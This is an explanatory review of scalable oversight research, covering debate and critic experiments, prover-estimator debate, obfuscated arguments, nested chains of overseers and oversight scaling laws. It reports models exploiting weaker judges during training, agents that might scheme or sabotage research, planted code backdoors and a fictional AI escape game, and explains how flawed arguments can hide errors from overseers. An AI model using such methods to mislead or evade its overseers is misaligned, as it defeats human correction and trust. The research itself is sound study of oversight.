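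Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairings, the judge's verdict after seeing only the answer and the critic's first assessment matched its verdict after a full debate in 94–99% of cases. More argument from the solver's side did not substitute for a critic. In the two Qwen pairings, the researchers had two consultants independently solve each problem and defend their answers. This did not clearly improve the larger pairing's score and worsened the smaller pairing's.

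### The two conditions

Elasky and colleagues conclude that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claim instead of taking it on trust.

They measured the first condition by comparing the critic's macro-F1 with that of a judge who saw only the answer. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic scored barely higher than the judge or slightly lower. In all five pairings, the strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them, but this helped the judge only where the critic also checked answers better than the judge did.

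In one programming problem, a judge met the second condition. The program had to build a tree, a branching structure in which every node except the root hangs from another node. A node's subtree consists of the node and everything below it, and the sizes of all the subtrees had to add up to a requested total. With *n* nodes, the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, when all the other nodes hang directly from the root. The program wrongly treated any total down to *n* as possible. Without a critic, the judge worked through the examples supplied with the problem, found no error and approved the program. The critic then pointed out the true minimum. The judge tried a case of its own, with three nodes and a requested total of 3. The smallest possible total for three nodes is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the judge rejected the program.

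In another problem, the correct output for an input of 0 was 1, but the program printed 4. The critic identified this case, although it misreported the output as 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table in which the program printed 1, based on a special rule that was not in the code, and approved the program with 99% confidence. Running the program once on this input would have settled the dispute, but the judge could only read the code.

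The researchers used Claude Opus to search the transcripts for signs of checking, such as working through the code. In the successful pairings, judges who reached the right verdict had done some checking themselves in 78–100% of cases. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% of cases without a critic but only 16–31% with one, and the smallest Qwen judge fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. A critic can therefore make a judge less careful. Nobody compared Claude's labels with a human reader's, so the exact rates are uncertain, but small labelling errors could not explain the large drop for gpt-oss.

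Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues call their proposed rule a hypothesis. The same two pairings failed both conditions, so the experiment can't show whether each condition matters separately. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones, and they included both logic pairings.

A further test fits the first condition. When the researchers replaced the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model, the gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The stronger judge already did better than the weaker one without a critic, so it had less to gain from one. The weaker judge scored 0.83 with a debate, slightly above the stronger judge's 0.81 in consultancy. This suggests that a good critic can make up for a modest shortfall in the judge's ability, which is encouraging for scalable oversight.

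But the critic also limits how well the judge can do. In the successful pairings, the judges scored within 3 points of their critics. The critic based on Opus 4.6 endorsed about half of the wrong answers, and its judge approved nearly as many. A judge who just copied a good critic would also match its score, so the behaviour review is the only evidence that these judges were checking. The critics also had no reason to mislead the judges, because the instructions said both participants could win.

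### Critics who are rewarded for winning

Training a critic to win changes its incentives. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this with mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained one model both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. A fixed, weaker model voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure the results.

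Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when training used the right answers. It also didn't decline after the peak, which is more useful than the higher peak itself. A developer without ground truth can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method is hard to use safely if accuracy falls with further training.

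The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long texts. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this, but a limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a complicated flaw. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably produces such exploitation unless developers restrict the debaters.

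Rebuttals may also matter more during training than in a single verdict. When the researchers used an even weaker judge, the solver learned to exploit it faster, but letting the solver answer the critic offset this. Elasky and colleagues had tested only fixed models, so the two findings are compatible.

### People who defer to the model

Any protocol for human overseers has to do better than simply believing the model. If a model is right 75% of the time, someone who accepts every answer is also right 75% of the time, despite detecting no errors.

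In Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, people working with an unreliable assistant outscored it. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Modulo Research, suggests that they did so partly by using something close to a simple strategy of answering the questions they knew and copying the assistant on the rest. Suppose the assistant gets 75% of questions right, and a participant knows the answers to 20%. If the assistant is also right on 75% of the remaining questions, the participant scores 20% + 60% = 80%. The participant beats the assistant without spotting a flaw in its reasoning, but would have no advantage if the assistant knew everything the participant knows.

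The transcripts for the exam questions fit this explanation. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. This doesn't prove that they were deferring, because people may also talk longer about harder questions. On the short-story questions, conversation length made no clear difference.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, GPT-3.5 alone answered 75% of the questions correctly, while people who could talk to it answered 69% correctly. Another group also read the model's arguments for both possible answers and scored 73%, which was not clearly different from the model's own score.

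In the main experiment, 106 people each answered 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer, knew that the model was usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. The group with the list got 73% right and the group without it got 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so neither group did better than someone who accepted every one without research.

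Participants tended to become more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support for the answer. One reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer" and concluded that the AI must be right. Participants did show some discernment, since their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong.

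GPT-4's guidance was mediocre. For the questions it had got wrong, subject experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A better critic than this 2023 model might have helped more. The researchers say their results show little about more elaborate protocols, such as debates over several rounds. They also knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight protocol than with a frontier model that argued for its own answer.

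*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, found that debate could overcome some false beliefs. People were asked to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. About half of them started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Participants then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy (consultancy). Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% with debate and fell from 51% to 49% with consultancy.

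However, guessing would score 50%, and the debate group started below that. A debate that only made people doubt a false belief and guess would therefore have raised their accuracy by about 9 of the 16 points. The consultancy group started at 51%, so guessing would not have raised its accuracy. Combining the verdicts of several people who had read the same debate worked better. Votes weighted by confidence were right 65% of the time, up from 46% before the debate. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

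### When the judge cannot check the disputed point

Carro and colleagues also tried weaker AI models as judges. After reading arguments for both sides, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% accuracy, but Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%, about chance. Debate could also reinforce a false belief. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold one, it chose the true statement 13% of the time before the debates and 8% afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a similar instruction, improved from 4% to 20%.

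Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested weak judges on much harder material. They selected 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In the debates, each model defended its original answer. In the collaborative version, the models looked for the *crux*, the premise or step that caused their disagreement, and could change their answers. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

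| How the judge decided | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Alone | 19.6% |
| After a debate | 49.2% |
| After reading separate arguments from the two models | 57.0% |
| After the models tried to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |
| For comparison: the more accurate model's own answers | 64.6% |

Judges scored much higher after a debate than the 19.6% they scored unaided, but debate reduced each question to two candidate answers, one of them right, so they could have scored 50% by guessing. On the hardest questions, from Humanity's Last Exam, they were right only 33–44% of the time after a debate, which is worse than guessing.

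The collaborative version did better, but the judge contributed little. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 cases out of 607. The accuracy came from the models' ability to correct each other. Collaboration may be a good way to get answers from honest models, and Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are broadly honest. But it is almost useless as a check by a weaker overseer, because the judge approves nearly everything the models agree on, including their shared mistakes. Someone who knew which model was usually better could have done slightly better than the collaboration by following that model.

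A judge who can't assess the disputed point has to guess, side with whoever sounds more convincing, or defer to a critic. Deferring is reasonable if the critic has a good record on similar questions with known answers, but the judge then relies on that record and not on the debate. More rounds of argument help only if they reach a point the judge can check. The critic may also be unable to find the flaw.

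Suppose the critic tells the official that the buyers on page 23 were richer, and the report's author answers that the model "absorbs income through regional fixed effects". An official who doesn't know what that means can't tell who is right, but could show the exchange to a statistician. The statistician would have to assess only one paragraph instead of forty pages, and might finish by Friday.

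## Arguments whose flaw no participant can locate

The official could take the dispute about page 23 to a statistician because the critic had named the page. Sometimes a critic has good reason to think a report is wrong but can't say where. For example, the report might predict far more lives saved than any similar scheme has achieved, while every step in it looks reasonable. Such a report is an obfuscated argument. Obfuscated arguments are the most serious technical objection to relying on AI helpers, because a weak overseer needs the helper to point to a specific flaw.

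### The physics debates

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how this difficulty arose in debates between people. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, had one person defend the right answer to a physics problem, such as one about an iceberg or a ball on a string, and another defend a wrong answer. The judges had to answer all five questions of a critical reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so they could follow an argument but the problems were too hard for them.

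At first the dishonest debaters won with simpler tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters avoided giving precise answers, so the new rules required both sides to state explicit claims. Others changed the meaning of a word partway through the debate, so the new rules let the opponent question one of the speaker's teammates, who had seen only the early part and couldn't adjust the meaning to suit what came later.

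Barnes and Christiano found no rule that stopped long, plausible arguments with a hidden flaw. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong but couldn't find the false step. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics problem they were studying. They published examples but no success rate, and nobody had systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. The experiments therefore show that people can build arguments whose flaw the honest debater can't find, but not how often this would happen.

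An example from formal logic shows how to build an argument whose flaw nobody can locate. To defend a false claim *F*, a debater picks a statement *A* that seems about 50% likely to be true, then asserts both "*A*" and "if *A* then *F*", which together imply *F*. If *A* is true, the second assertion is false. If *A* is false, the first assertion is false, and the second counts as true because logicians treat any "if" statement with a false premise as true. So exactly one of the two is false, and nobody can tell which without knowing whether *A* is true. The debater can split each assertion the same way, using a new statement each time. After seven rounds, the argument has 128 steps, exactly one of which is false.

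### One false step in a hundred

Suppose the heat-pump report has 100 steps, its conclusion depends on all of them, and exactly one is false. Neither the author nor the critic knows which one. The official has time to examine five steps and, we generously assume, always recognises a false step when examining it. With no guidance on where to look, the official has a 5% chance of finding the flaw.

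The critic can say only that something must be wrong and that each step has a 1% chance of being the culprit. The author answers that if there were a flaw, the critic would name it. This is a good argument when critics usually find the flaws that exist. Suppose half of all such reports are flawed, and the critic never names a flaw in a sound one:

| Critic's chance of finding an existing flaw | Chance that the report is flawed if the critic names nothing |
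|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 5% | 49% |

In the last row, the official can infer almost nothing from the critic's failure to name a flaw. To interpret that failure, the official would have to know how often the critic finds flaws in arguments like this one, and a critic who finds 90% of the flaws in ordinary reports may find 5% here. The critic's past record is even less reliable if the developer trained the author against this critic, because training favours the flaws that the critic misses.

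The official could reject every long report whose critic objects without naming a flaw. That would catch all the flawed reports, but a dishonest critic can raise the same vague objection to a sound one, so the official would reject sound reports too. Checking a few steps hardly helps to tell them apart, because five steps from the flawed report are all true 95% of the time, compared with always for a sound report.

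The overseer also cannot judge an argument by adding up doubts about its individual steps. Someone who is 99% sure of each of 100 steps, and treats the doubts as independent, should be only 37% sure that all of them are true. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem when they tried to write out honest arguments in full. With less than half of each argument written out, there were already around 30 claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

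A critic can be certain that a conclusion is false and still be unable to locate the flaw in the argument for it. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that the number is prime, split the possible values of its smaller factor into 100 ranges, and assert for each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one assertion is false, and a critic who could name it would have made progress towards factoring the number.

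Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool a judge for long. The critic could explain that errors in the proof behind the quick test would be much easier to find than a factor, so failing to find an error is stronger evidence than failing to find a factor. In the physics debates, however, the honest side's suspicion might rest on a feeling that an approach was going to get messy. That feeling can be good evidence for someone who developed it by solving many problems, but it's hard to convey to a judge without that experience.

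### Other methods that rely on explanations

Irving described a more general form of the problem to 80,000 Hours. Even a superintelligent model would have limits, so it could give only some of the reasons why a claim is true or false. If it is good at finding evidence for a claim and bad at finding the counter-evidence that would defeat it, the judge will accept the claim by default. This can happen without anyone planning to deceive, because training rewards whatever convinces the judge and so leads the model to subjects where it can argue only one side.

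He thinks there is a good chance that any method of scalable oversight will run into this problem once people can no longer judge the work themselves. He named two methods besides debate. *Amplification* breaks a question into smaller ones, has copies of a model answer them, and combines the answers. In *constitutional AI*, a model grades outputs against a list of written principles.

The problem is clearer in amplification than in constitutional AI. A reply to Barnes and Christiano's post explains that amplification's counterpart to an obfuscated argument is a breakdown containing questions the model can't answer. An overseer can't always tell a bad breakdown with a wrong answer from a good one with a right answer without going through every part. Irving didn't explain in the interview how the problem would arise in constitutional AI, but a model that grades an argument can also miss counter-evidence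 it can't produce.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a protocol in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. The *prover* defends an answer. The critic becomes an *estimator*, who only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and the prover has to show that these estimates are wrong. A debate goes as follows:

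1. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is. The prover gets a small starting reward, which is larger on average if the estimator favours the prover's answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right, then splits the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including the chance of each combination of them being true.
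4. These probabilities imply a new probability for the claim. If it differs from the old one in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses the difference.
5. The prover picks a subclaim whose estimate seems wrong, and steps 2 to 4 start again with that subclaim.
6. In the last round the claim is small enough for a person to judge, and the prover gains or loses according to how the estimate compares with the person's verdict.

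Each side gains what the other loses, and the stakes rise each round so that an honest prover who lost earlier can recover the loss once the estimator's numbers become inconsistent.

In a simplified case, the prover splits the argument with one false step in 100 into all 100 steps at once. The estimator reports that the conclusion is certainly false and that exactly one step is false, with every step equally likely to be the false one, so each step has a 99% chance of being true. These probabilities are consistent with each other, so the prover gains nothing in step 4.

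The prover now picks a step and says that 99% is too low. The prover gains 0.01 if the step is true, which happens 99 times in 100, and loses 0.99 if it's the false one. The average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0, and it is also zero if the prover says "too high". So a prover who can't locate the flaw can't gain from it on average, and the estimator doesn't need to locate it to prevent such a gain.

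But suppose the argument is sound and a dishonest estimator gives exactly the same numbers. The prover says "too low" and gains 0.01 every time. The estimator has called a true conclusion certainly false, but the prover's reward for exposing it is this small because the estimate for each step was only one percentage point too low.

### What the proof needs

To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require honest arguments to be *stable*, which roughly means that small errors about the parts can't add up to a large error about the whole. More exactly, an argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an *ε* probability of being judged wrongly, the conclusion has at most a *ρε* probability of being wrong. For the 100-step chain, *ρ* is 100, because a 1% chance of error at each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

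Their example of a stable argument is the claim that most studies support a drug, when 80 out of 120 do. Critics would have to overturn 20 of those 80 to remove the majority. If they picked the 20 at random, each supporting study would have a 1 in 4 chance of being picked, which gives *ρ* = 4. If only 50 out of 99 studies supported the drug, overturning any one of those 50 would remove the majority, and *ρ* would be 50.

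The other condition, *provability*, requires the prover to be able to correctly answer every subclaim that could come up, so a correct hunch about the main claim isn't enough.

The paper then proves two things. Let *d* be the number of times the debate splits a claim.

- When both conditions hold for nearly all questions, an honest prover earns on average at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on nearly all of them, however the estimator behaves.
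- Against any prover, some estimator can keep the average reward to *c*/*ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*, where *c* is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and *η* is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computing power. This holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable and obfuscated.

With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 3, an honest prover who meets the conditions on every question earns at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. A prover who is right 80% of the time earns at most about 0.0031 plus the margin. The honest prover earns more if the margin is small enough, but training would have to be sensitive to a difference of less than 0.001.

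The estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover if the prover splits claims into very few parts. The bound on the estimator's size contains the factor 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. A 100-step argument would therefore take several rounds of splitting. The guarantee also holds only on average, so the judge may still be wrong on a particular question.

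The proof shows that a good estimator exists but gives no practical way to find one. It starts with uninformative estimates and corrects them wherever the prover could still distinguish them from the truth. Each correction requires the true answers, so nobody can carry out the procedure. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds an estimator about as good.

In the first version of the paper, the definition of stability didn't support the main theorem. Three of the six authors found the error and fixed it.

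The most important restriction for this report's question came up in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary posted on the AI Alignment Forum. A reader asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the two are supposed to have the same knowledge and similar computing power, as two copies of one model would. If the prover is a stronger model, the guarantee fails. The protocol may therefore let a weak person oversee a strong model, but only if the estimator is about as strong as that model.

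### Choosing steps at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the protocol for the same class of stable arguments. The critic wins immediately if it shows that the prover's argument is too unstable. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that subclaim. If the prover's main answer is wrong, each round has at least a 1 in *ρ* chance of moving to another wrong answer. A person judges the last answer.

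With *ρ* = 4 and three rounds, a single debate exposes a wrong answer at least 1 time in 64, so about 190 debates would expose it with 95% probability. That's a lot of debates for one question, but the guarantee applies to each question separately, and the critic doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if asking a person is the only way to find out whether a basic step is true. To judge a 100-step chain correctly at least 95% of the time, whether or not it has a flaw, a judge needs people's verdicts on at least 90 of the steps, even with an honest assistant. The limit doesn't apply if a critic can recognise a false step by understanding it, but no critic can do this in an obfuscated argument. Interactive proofs avoid similar limits by using the internal structure of a computation, but Li and colleagues think it implausible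 that anyone could do the same with human judgement.

### Barnes's objection

Barnes was impressed by the technical work in the 2025 paper. But she commented on the forum that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also found the title a bit misleading.

Irving agreed. He said he wanted datasets designed to bring out obfuscated arguments, and more experiments with people, because the later studies of scalable oversight had been too weak to detect the problem.

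Jacob Pfau, who was working with Irving at the UK's AI Security Institute, was less ready to concede. He suggested that obfuscated arguments can now only keep true claims from being accepted, since the paper shows how to stop false ones from winning, and that most people who knew about the problem should find this significant. Barnes answered that she had always seen it that way, since anyone can ignore every argument that might be obfuscated and so avoid being fooled. The original post was about how to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and she didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in it.

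Barnes is right, because in the calculation above a prover with a sound 100-step chain earns hardly more than one with a flawed chain, so a judge still can't use the chain. The protocol is better than rejecting all long arguments, because it accepts those that rest on plenty of separate evidence. How useful it is depends on how many important questions have such arguments.

Brown-Cohen and Irving say they haven't settled this. They can show that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth, but someone has to judge whether the evidence is independent. Ten heat-pump studies that all compared buyers with non-buyers would look like ten pieces of evidence, but all could be wrong for the same reason. For mathematics, where a proof needs every step, they suggest having the debaters supply Lean proofs and reserving the protocol for claims that rest on less exact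 evidence. A proof assistant can check all 100 steps, so nobody has to know where the flaw is.

Barnes saw two other reasons for hope. First, obfuscated arguments may be hard to construct in practice, or rare because an honest debater can usually find a short, stable argument for what they know. She thought the people in her experiments might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence. Second, someone may find a protocol that recognises when the debaters would have been able to find a flaw if there were one, so that their failure to find one would again be evidence that the argument is sound.

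### What the safety case assumes

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage the research, for instance by faking results. The case depends on avoiding obfuscated arguments.

To argue that debate training makes the agent answer correctly, Buhl and colleagues imagine a procedure that would take far too much computation to run. It would write out every possible argument and counter-argument and put each line of debate before a simulated human judge. They assume that this procedure would mostly give true answers, and that debate gives nearly the same answers while following only one line. Obfuscated arguments would make the second assumption false, because the full procedure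 would eventually reach the false step and a single debate probably wouldn't.

The safety case relies on prover-estimator debate to avoid arguments whose flaw no participant can locate, and that protocol depends on questions being stable. In its diagram, the box for evidence that relevant questions are stable is empty. According to the safety case, the protocol returns no answer if a question isn't stable, which is safe but not useful. A company that got no answer to most of its research questions would be under pressure to use the agent's work anyway.

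Prover-estimator debate also brings back a problem that the physics debates had dealt with. A prover can define a term differently in two subclaims, and a person who judges only the last small claim won't see the mismatch. Barnes and Christiano's rule about questioning a teammate was meant to catch this, but prover-estimator debate has no equivalent. Buhl and colleagues hope someone can combine the two, but they don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety case based on this approach.

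### Experiments since 2025

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe their experiment as the first full test of prover-estimator debate. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on reasoning tasks with long texts and checkable answers. They report that the incentives went wrong even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions. This result is consistent with the theorem, which establishes only that a suitable estimator exists, but it suggests that ordinary training may not produce one.

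Other recent experiments on debate give more encouraging results but don't test for this problem. Kenton and colleagues measured whether debate training made a model's mathematical answers more accurate. *debate with self play best of n optimization* reports that when researchers selected a model's answers to please a weaker judge, adding rounds of debate reduced the damage from exploiting the judge's mistakes. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish a critic that failed to detect a flaw from one that detected a flaw but couldn't locate it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes avoiding obfuscated arguments as an area of active research.

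Pfau proposed a test in which the debaters can see a textbook proof and the judge can't. They argue about whether the textbook uses a particular theorem to prove another. A dishonest debater could describe a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue from what makes a proof natural. Barnes would like experiments that test whether well-trained judges who study each case closely get the right answer very reliably, not just more often than a comparison group.

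A more direct test would be to plant one false step in arguments of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, tell a critic as capable as the author that the conclusion is false, and record how often it identifies the step. If the critic's success rate fell towards chance as the arguments grew longer, its failure to find a flaw in a long report would be very little evidence that the report was sound.

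## Chains of overseers and the growing capability gap

Prover-estimator debate needs an estimator about as strong as the prover, so the estimator would have to be another AI system. More simply, the official could give the heat-pump report to a more capable model and ask whether the report is sound. In both cases the official has to decide whether to trust the checker. A still more capable model could check the checker, but nobody has a stronger model to check the most capable one.

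The usual answer to the capability gap is *nested oversight*, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one. If the stronger system passes, it becomes trusted and checks the next. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes such a plan for AI safety research. People first confirm that Agent 0 is not scheming. Agent 0 then helps produce the evidence that Agent 1 is not scheming, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on. The hope is that if the gaps are small, each agent will be able to do the research needed to make the next one safe. According to *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, this kind of bootstrapping is central to the plans of Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

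Irving, a co-author of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, told 80,000 Hours that even today's algorithms might work if a perfect model could be sent back in time to supervise its own training. In practice, weaker models have to guide stronger ones, and he said "we just don't know" whether that works. Experiments on current models may not settle the question. Irving said that when these models argue back and forth, their accuracy decays after a few turns, which he would not expect of a superintelligent model.

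At each link, people also have to establish that Agent 1 is not scheming and that they can assess its research well enough to rely on it when they evaluate Agent 2. An honest agent with poor judgement could also break the chain.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no chain of overseers can end in certainty, based on Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result about halting to almost any question about what a program does. A supervisor able to audit any general AI system would itself be a general AI system, so adding another supervisor only moves the unchecked system up a level. This rules out a method that certifies every possible system without error, but it doesn't show how often a particular chain would fail, which the paper calls an empirical question.

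### Rating overseers like chess players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often a chain would fail. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. If the opponent's rating is *D* points higher, a player's expected chance of winning is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

Equally rated players each have a 50% chance of winning. A player rated 200 points lower than the opponent has a 24% chance, and one rated 400 points lower has a 9% chance.

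The researchers had language models play games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an attacker. They rated each model separately as an overseer and as an attacker, then compared both ratings with its general ability. They measured general ability by the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise steadily, then level off. They first tested this on a game in which two players take turns raising a count by 1 to 4, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who always leaves the count at 1, 6, 11 or 16 cannot lose, so once a model has discovered this, being more capable doesn't help it. The results roughly followed the expected pattern.

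They then fitted lines to the results of four oversight games:

| Game | What the overseer must do | What changed as models became more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, identify the secret killer through discussion and votes | Both sides improved, overseers faster |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Judges improved, debaters did not |
| Backdoor Code | Notice that a program contains a hidden malicious function | Attackers improved much faster than overseers |
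| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping from a fictional company, in a story told by a third model | Overseers improved, attackers hardly did |

A growing capability gap is therefore more dangerous in some games than in others. In the code game, overseers started with an advantage, but the fitted lines imply that attackers would eventually overtake them. The debate result is more encouraging, although on one of the four question sets neither judges nor debaters improved much.

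### Smaller gaps, more chances to fail

Suppose a trusted system has to oversee one that is 400 points more capable. Developers can attempt this in one step, or add a system halfway between the two so that each overseer faces a gap of only 200 points. The chain succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

The table applies Engels and colleagues' formula to two invented games. In the even game, an overseer and an attacker of equal general ability each win half the time. In the other, the overseer has a head start of 400 rating points. In both games, each extra point of general ability raises a model's game rating by one point.

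| Steps | Gap at each step | Even game: each step | Even game: whole chain | Head start: each step | Head start: whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9% | 9% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 24% | 6% | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 100 | 36% | 2% | 85% | 52% |

In the even game, adding steps makes the chain less likely to succeed, because every step must succeed and the overseer never has a better than even chance at any of them, however small the gap becomes. With the head start, two steps are better than one, but four are worse than two. Longer chains become more useful as the total gap grows. With an 800-point gap and the same head start, a single step succeeds 9% of the time and a chain of four succeeds 33% of the time.

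A ten-step chain of overseers has a 99% chance of succeeding only if each step succeeds with about 99.9% probability. For that, the overseer's rating in the game must be about 1,200 points higher than that of the system it checks.

The calculation treats the steps as independent. If the same conditions make every step succeed or fail, the chain succeeds more often than the product of the steps' success rates. For example, two steps that each succeed 90% of the time will both succeed 81% of the time if they are independent, but 90% of the time if they always fail together. But if they always fail together, a later overseer will never catch what an earlier one missed.

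### Success across a gap of 400 points

For each of the four games, Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines and chose the number of steps with the best chance of success. At a total gap of 400 points, they predicted that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. Success generally became less likely as the gap grew.

Debate leads mostly because it has only two possible answers. A judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time, so Debate's 51.7% is barely better than chance.

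The other figures are also hard to interpret. The models' Arena ratings ranged only from 1103 to 1377, a difference of 274 points, so any estimate for a gap of 400 is an extrapolation. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest attackers won at most about half their games against the weakest overseers. The predicted 10% therefore depends heavily on the lines continuing beyond the models tested. Those models are from early 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much more capable.

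Backdoor Code is the closest of the four games to checking reasoning, since the overseer reads a program and looks for a fault. But the overseer saw only programs with working backdoors. An overseer that flagged every program would never have lost, so the game measures a detection rate but not a false alarm rate. More capable attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked, and the working ones were no harder to spot.

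Wargames measures something less like oversight, because the narrator decides whether the escape succeeds. The narrator also reused characters. Dr. Anya Sharma, a scientist the AI system tries to manipulate, appeared in 12% of the games. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that planning an escape in a story is very different from escaping.

None of the games tests whether a system that passes a check becomes a reliable overseer itself, which is what a chain most depends on. Developers who catch a backdoor learn that a model is untrustworthy, but they still have to produce one they can trust. The attackers were also following instructions to deceive, so the results provide little evidence about honest errors, such as the one on page 23.

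The percentages are therefore poor forecasts of real oversight. The more useful result is that a chain's success depends on how well its overseers can check compared with how well the overseen systems can get past them.

### Overseers that make the same mistakes

An extra overseer, like an extra human reviewer, helps only if it sometimes detects problems the others miss. Suppose every model in a chain has learned from published studies that compare heat-pump buyers with other households, and none of them flags a problem on page 23. A panel of such models would approve the report unanimously.

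Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Good models often agree simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. If *o* is the observed agreement and *e* is the expected agreement, the similarity is

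(*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

If two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right and are independent, both will be right on 64% of the questions and they will choose the same wrong answer on 1.3%, so their expected agreement, *e*, is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, their similarity is 0.42. A score of 0 means they are no more alike than independent models, and 1 is the maximum. The full measure, CAPA, also accounts for the probability each model gives each answer.

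Nine models then judged the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Some of the higher scores were deserved, because more accurate models also tended to resemble the judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation for each judge was between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, one Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% to 41%.

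Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. If it continues, AI overseers will share more blind spots as people depend on them more.

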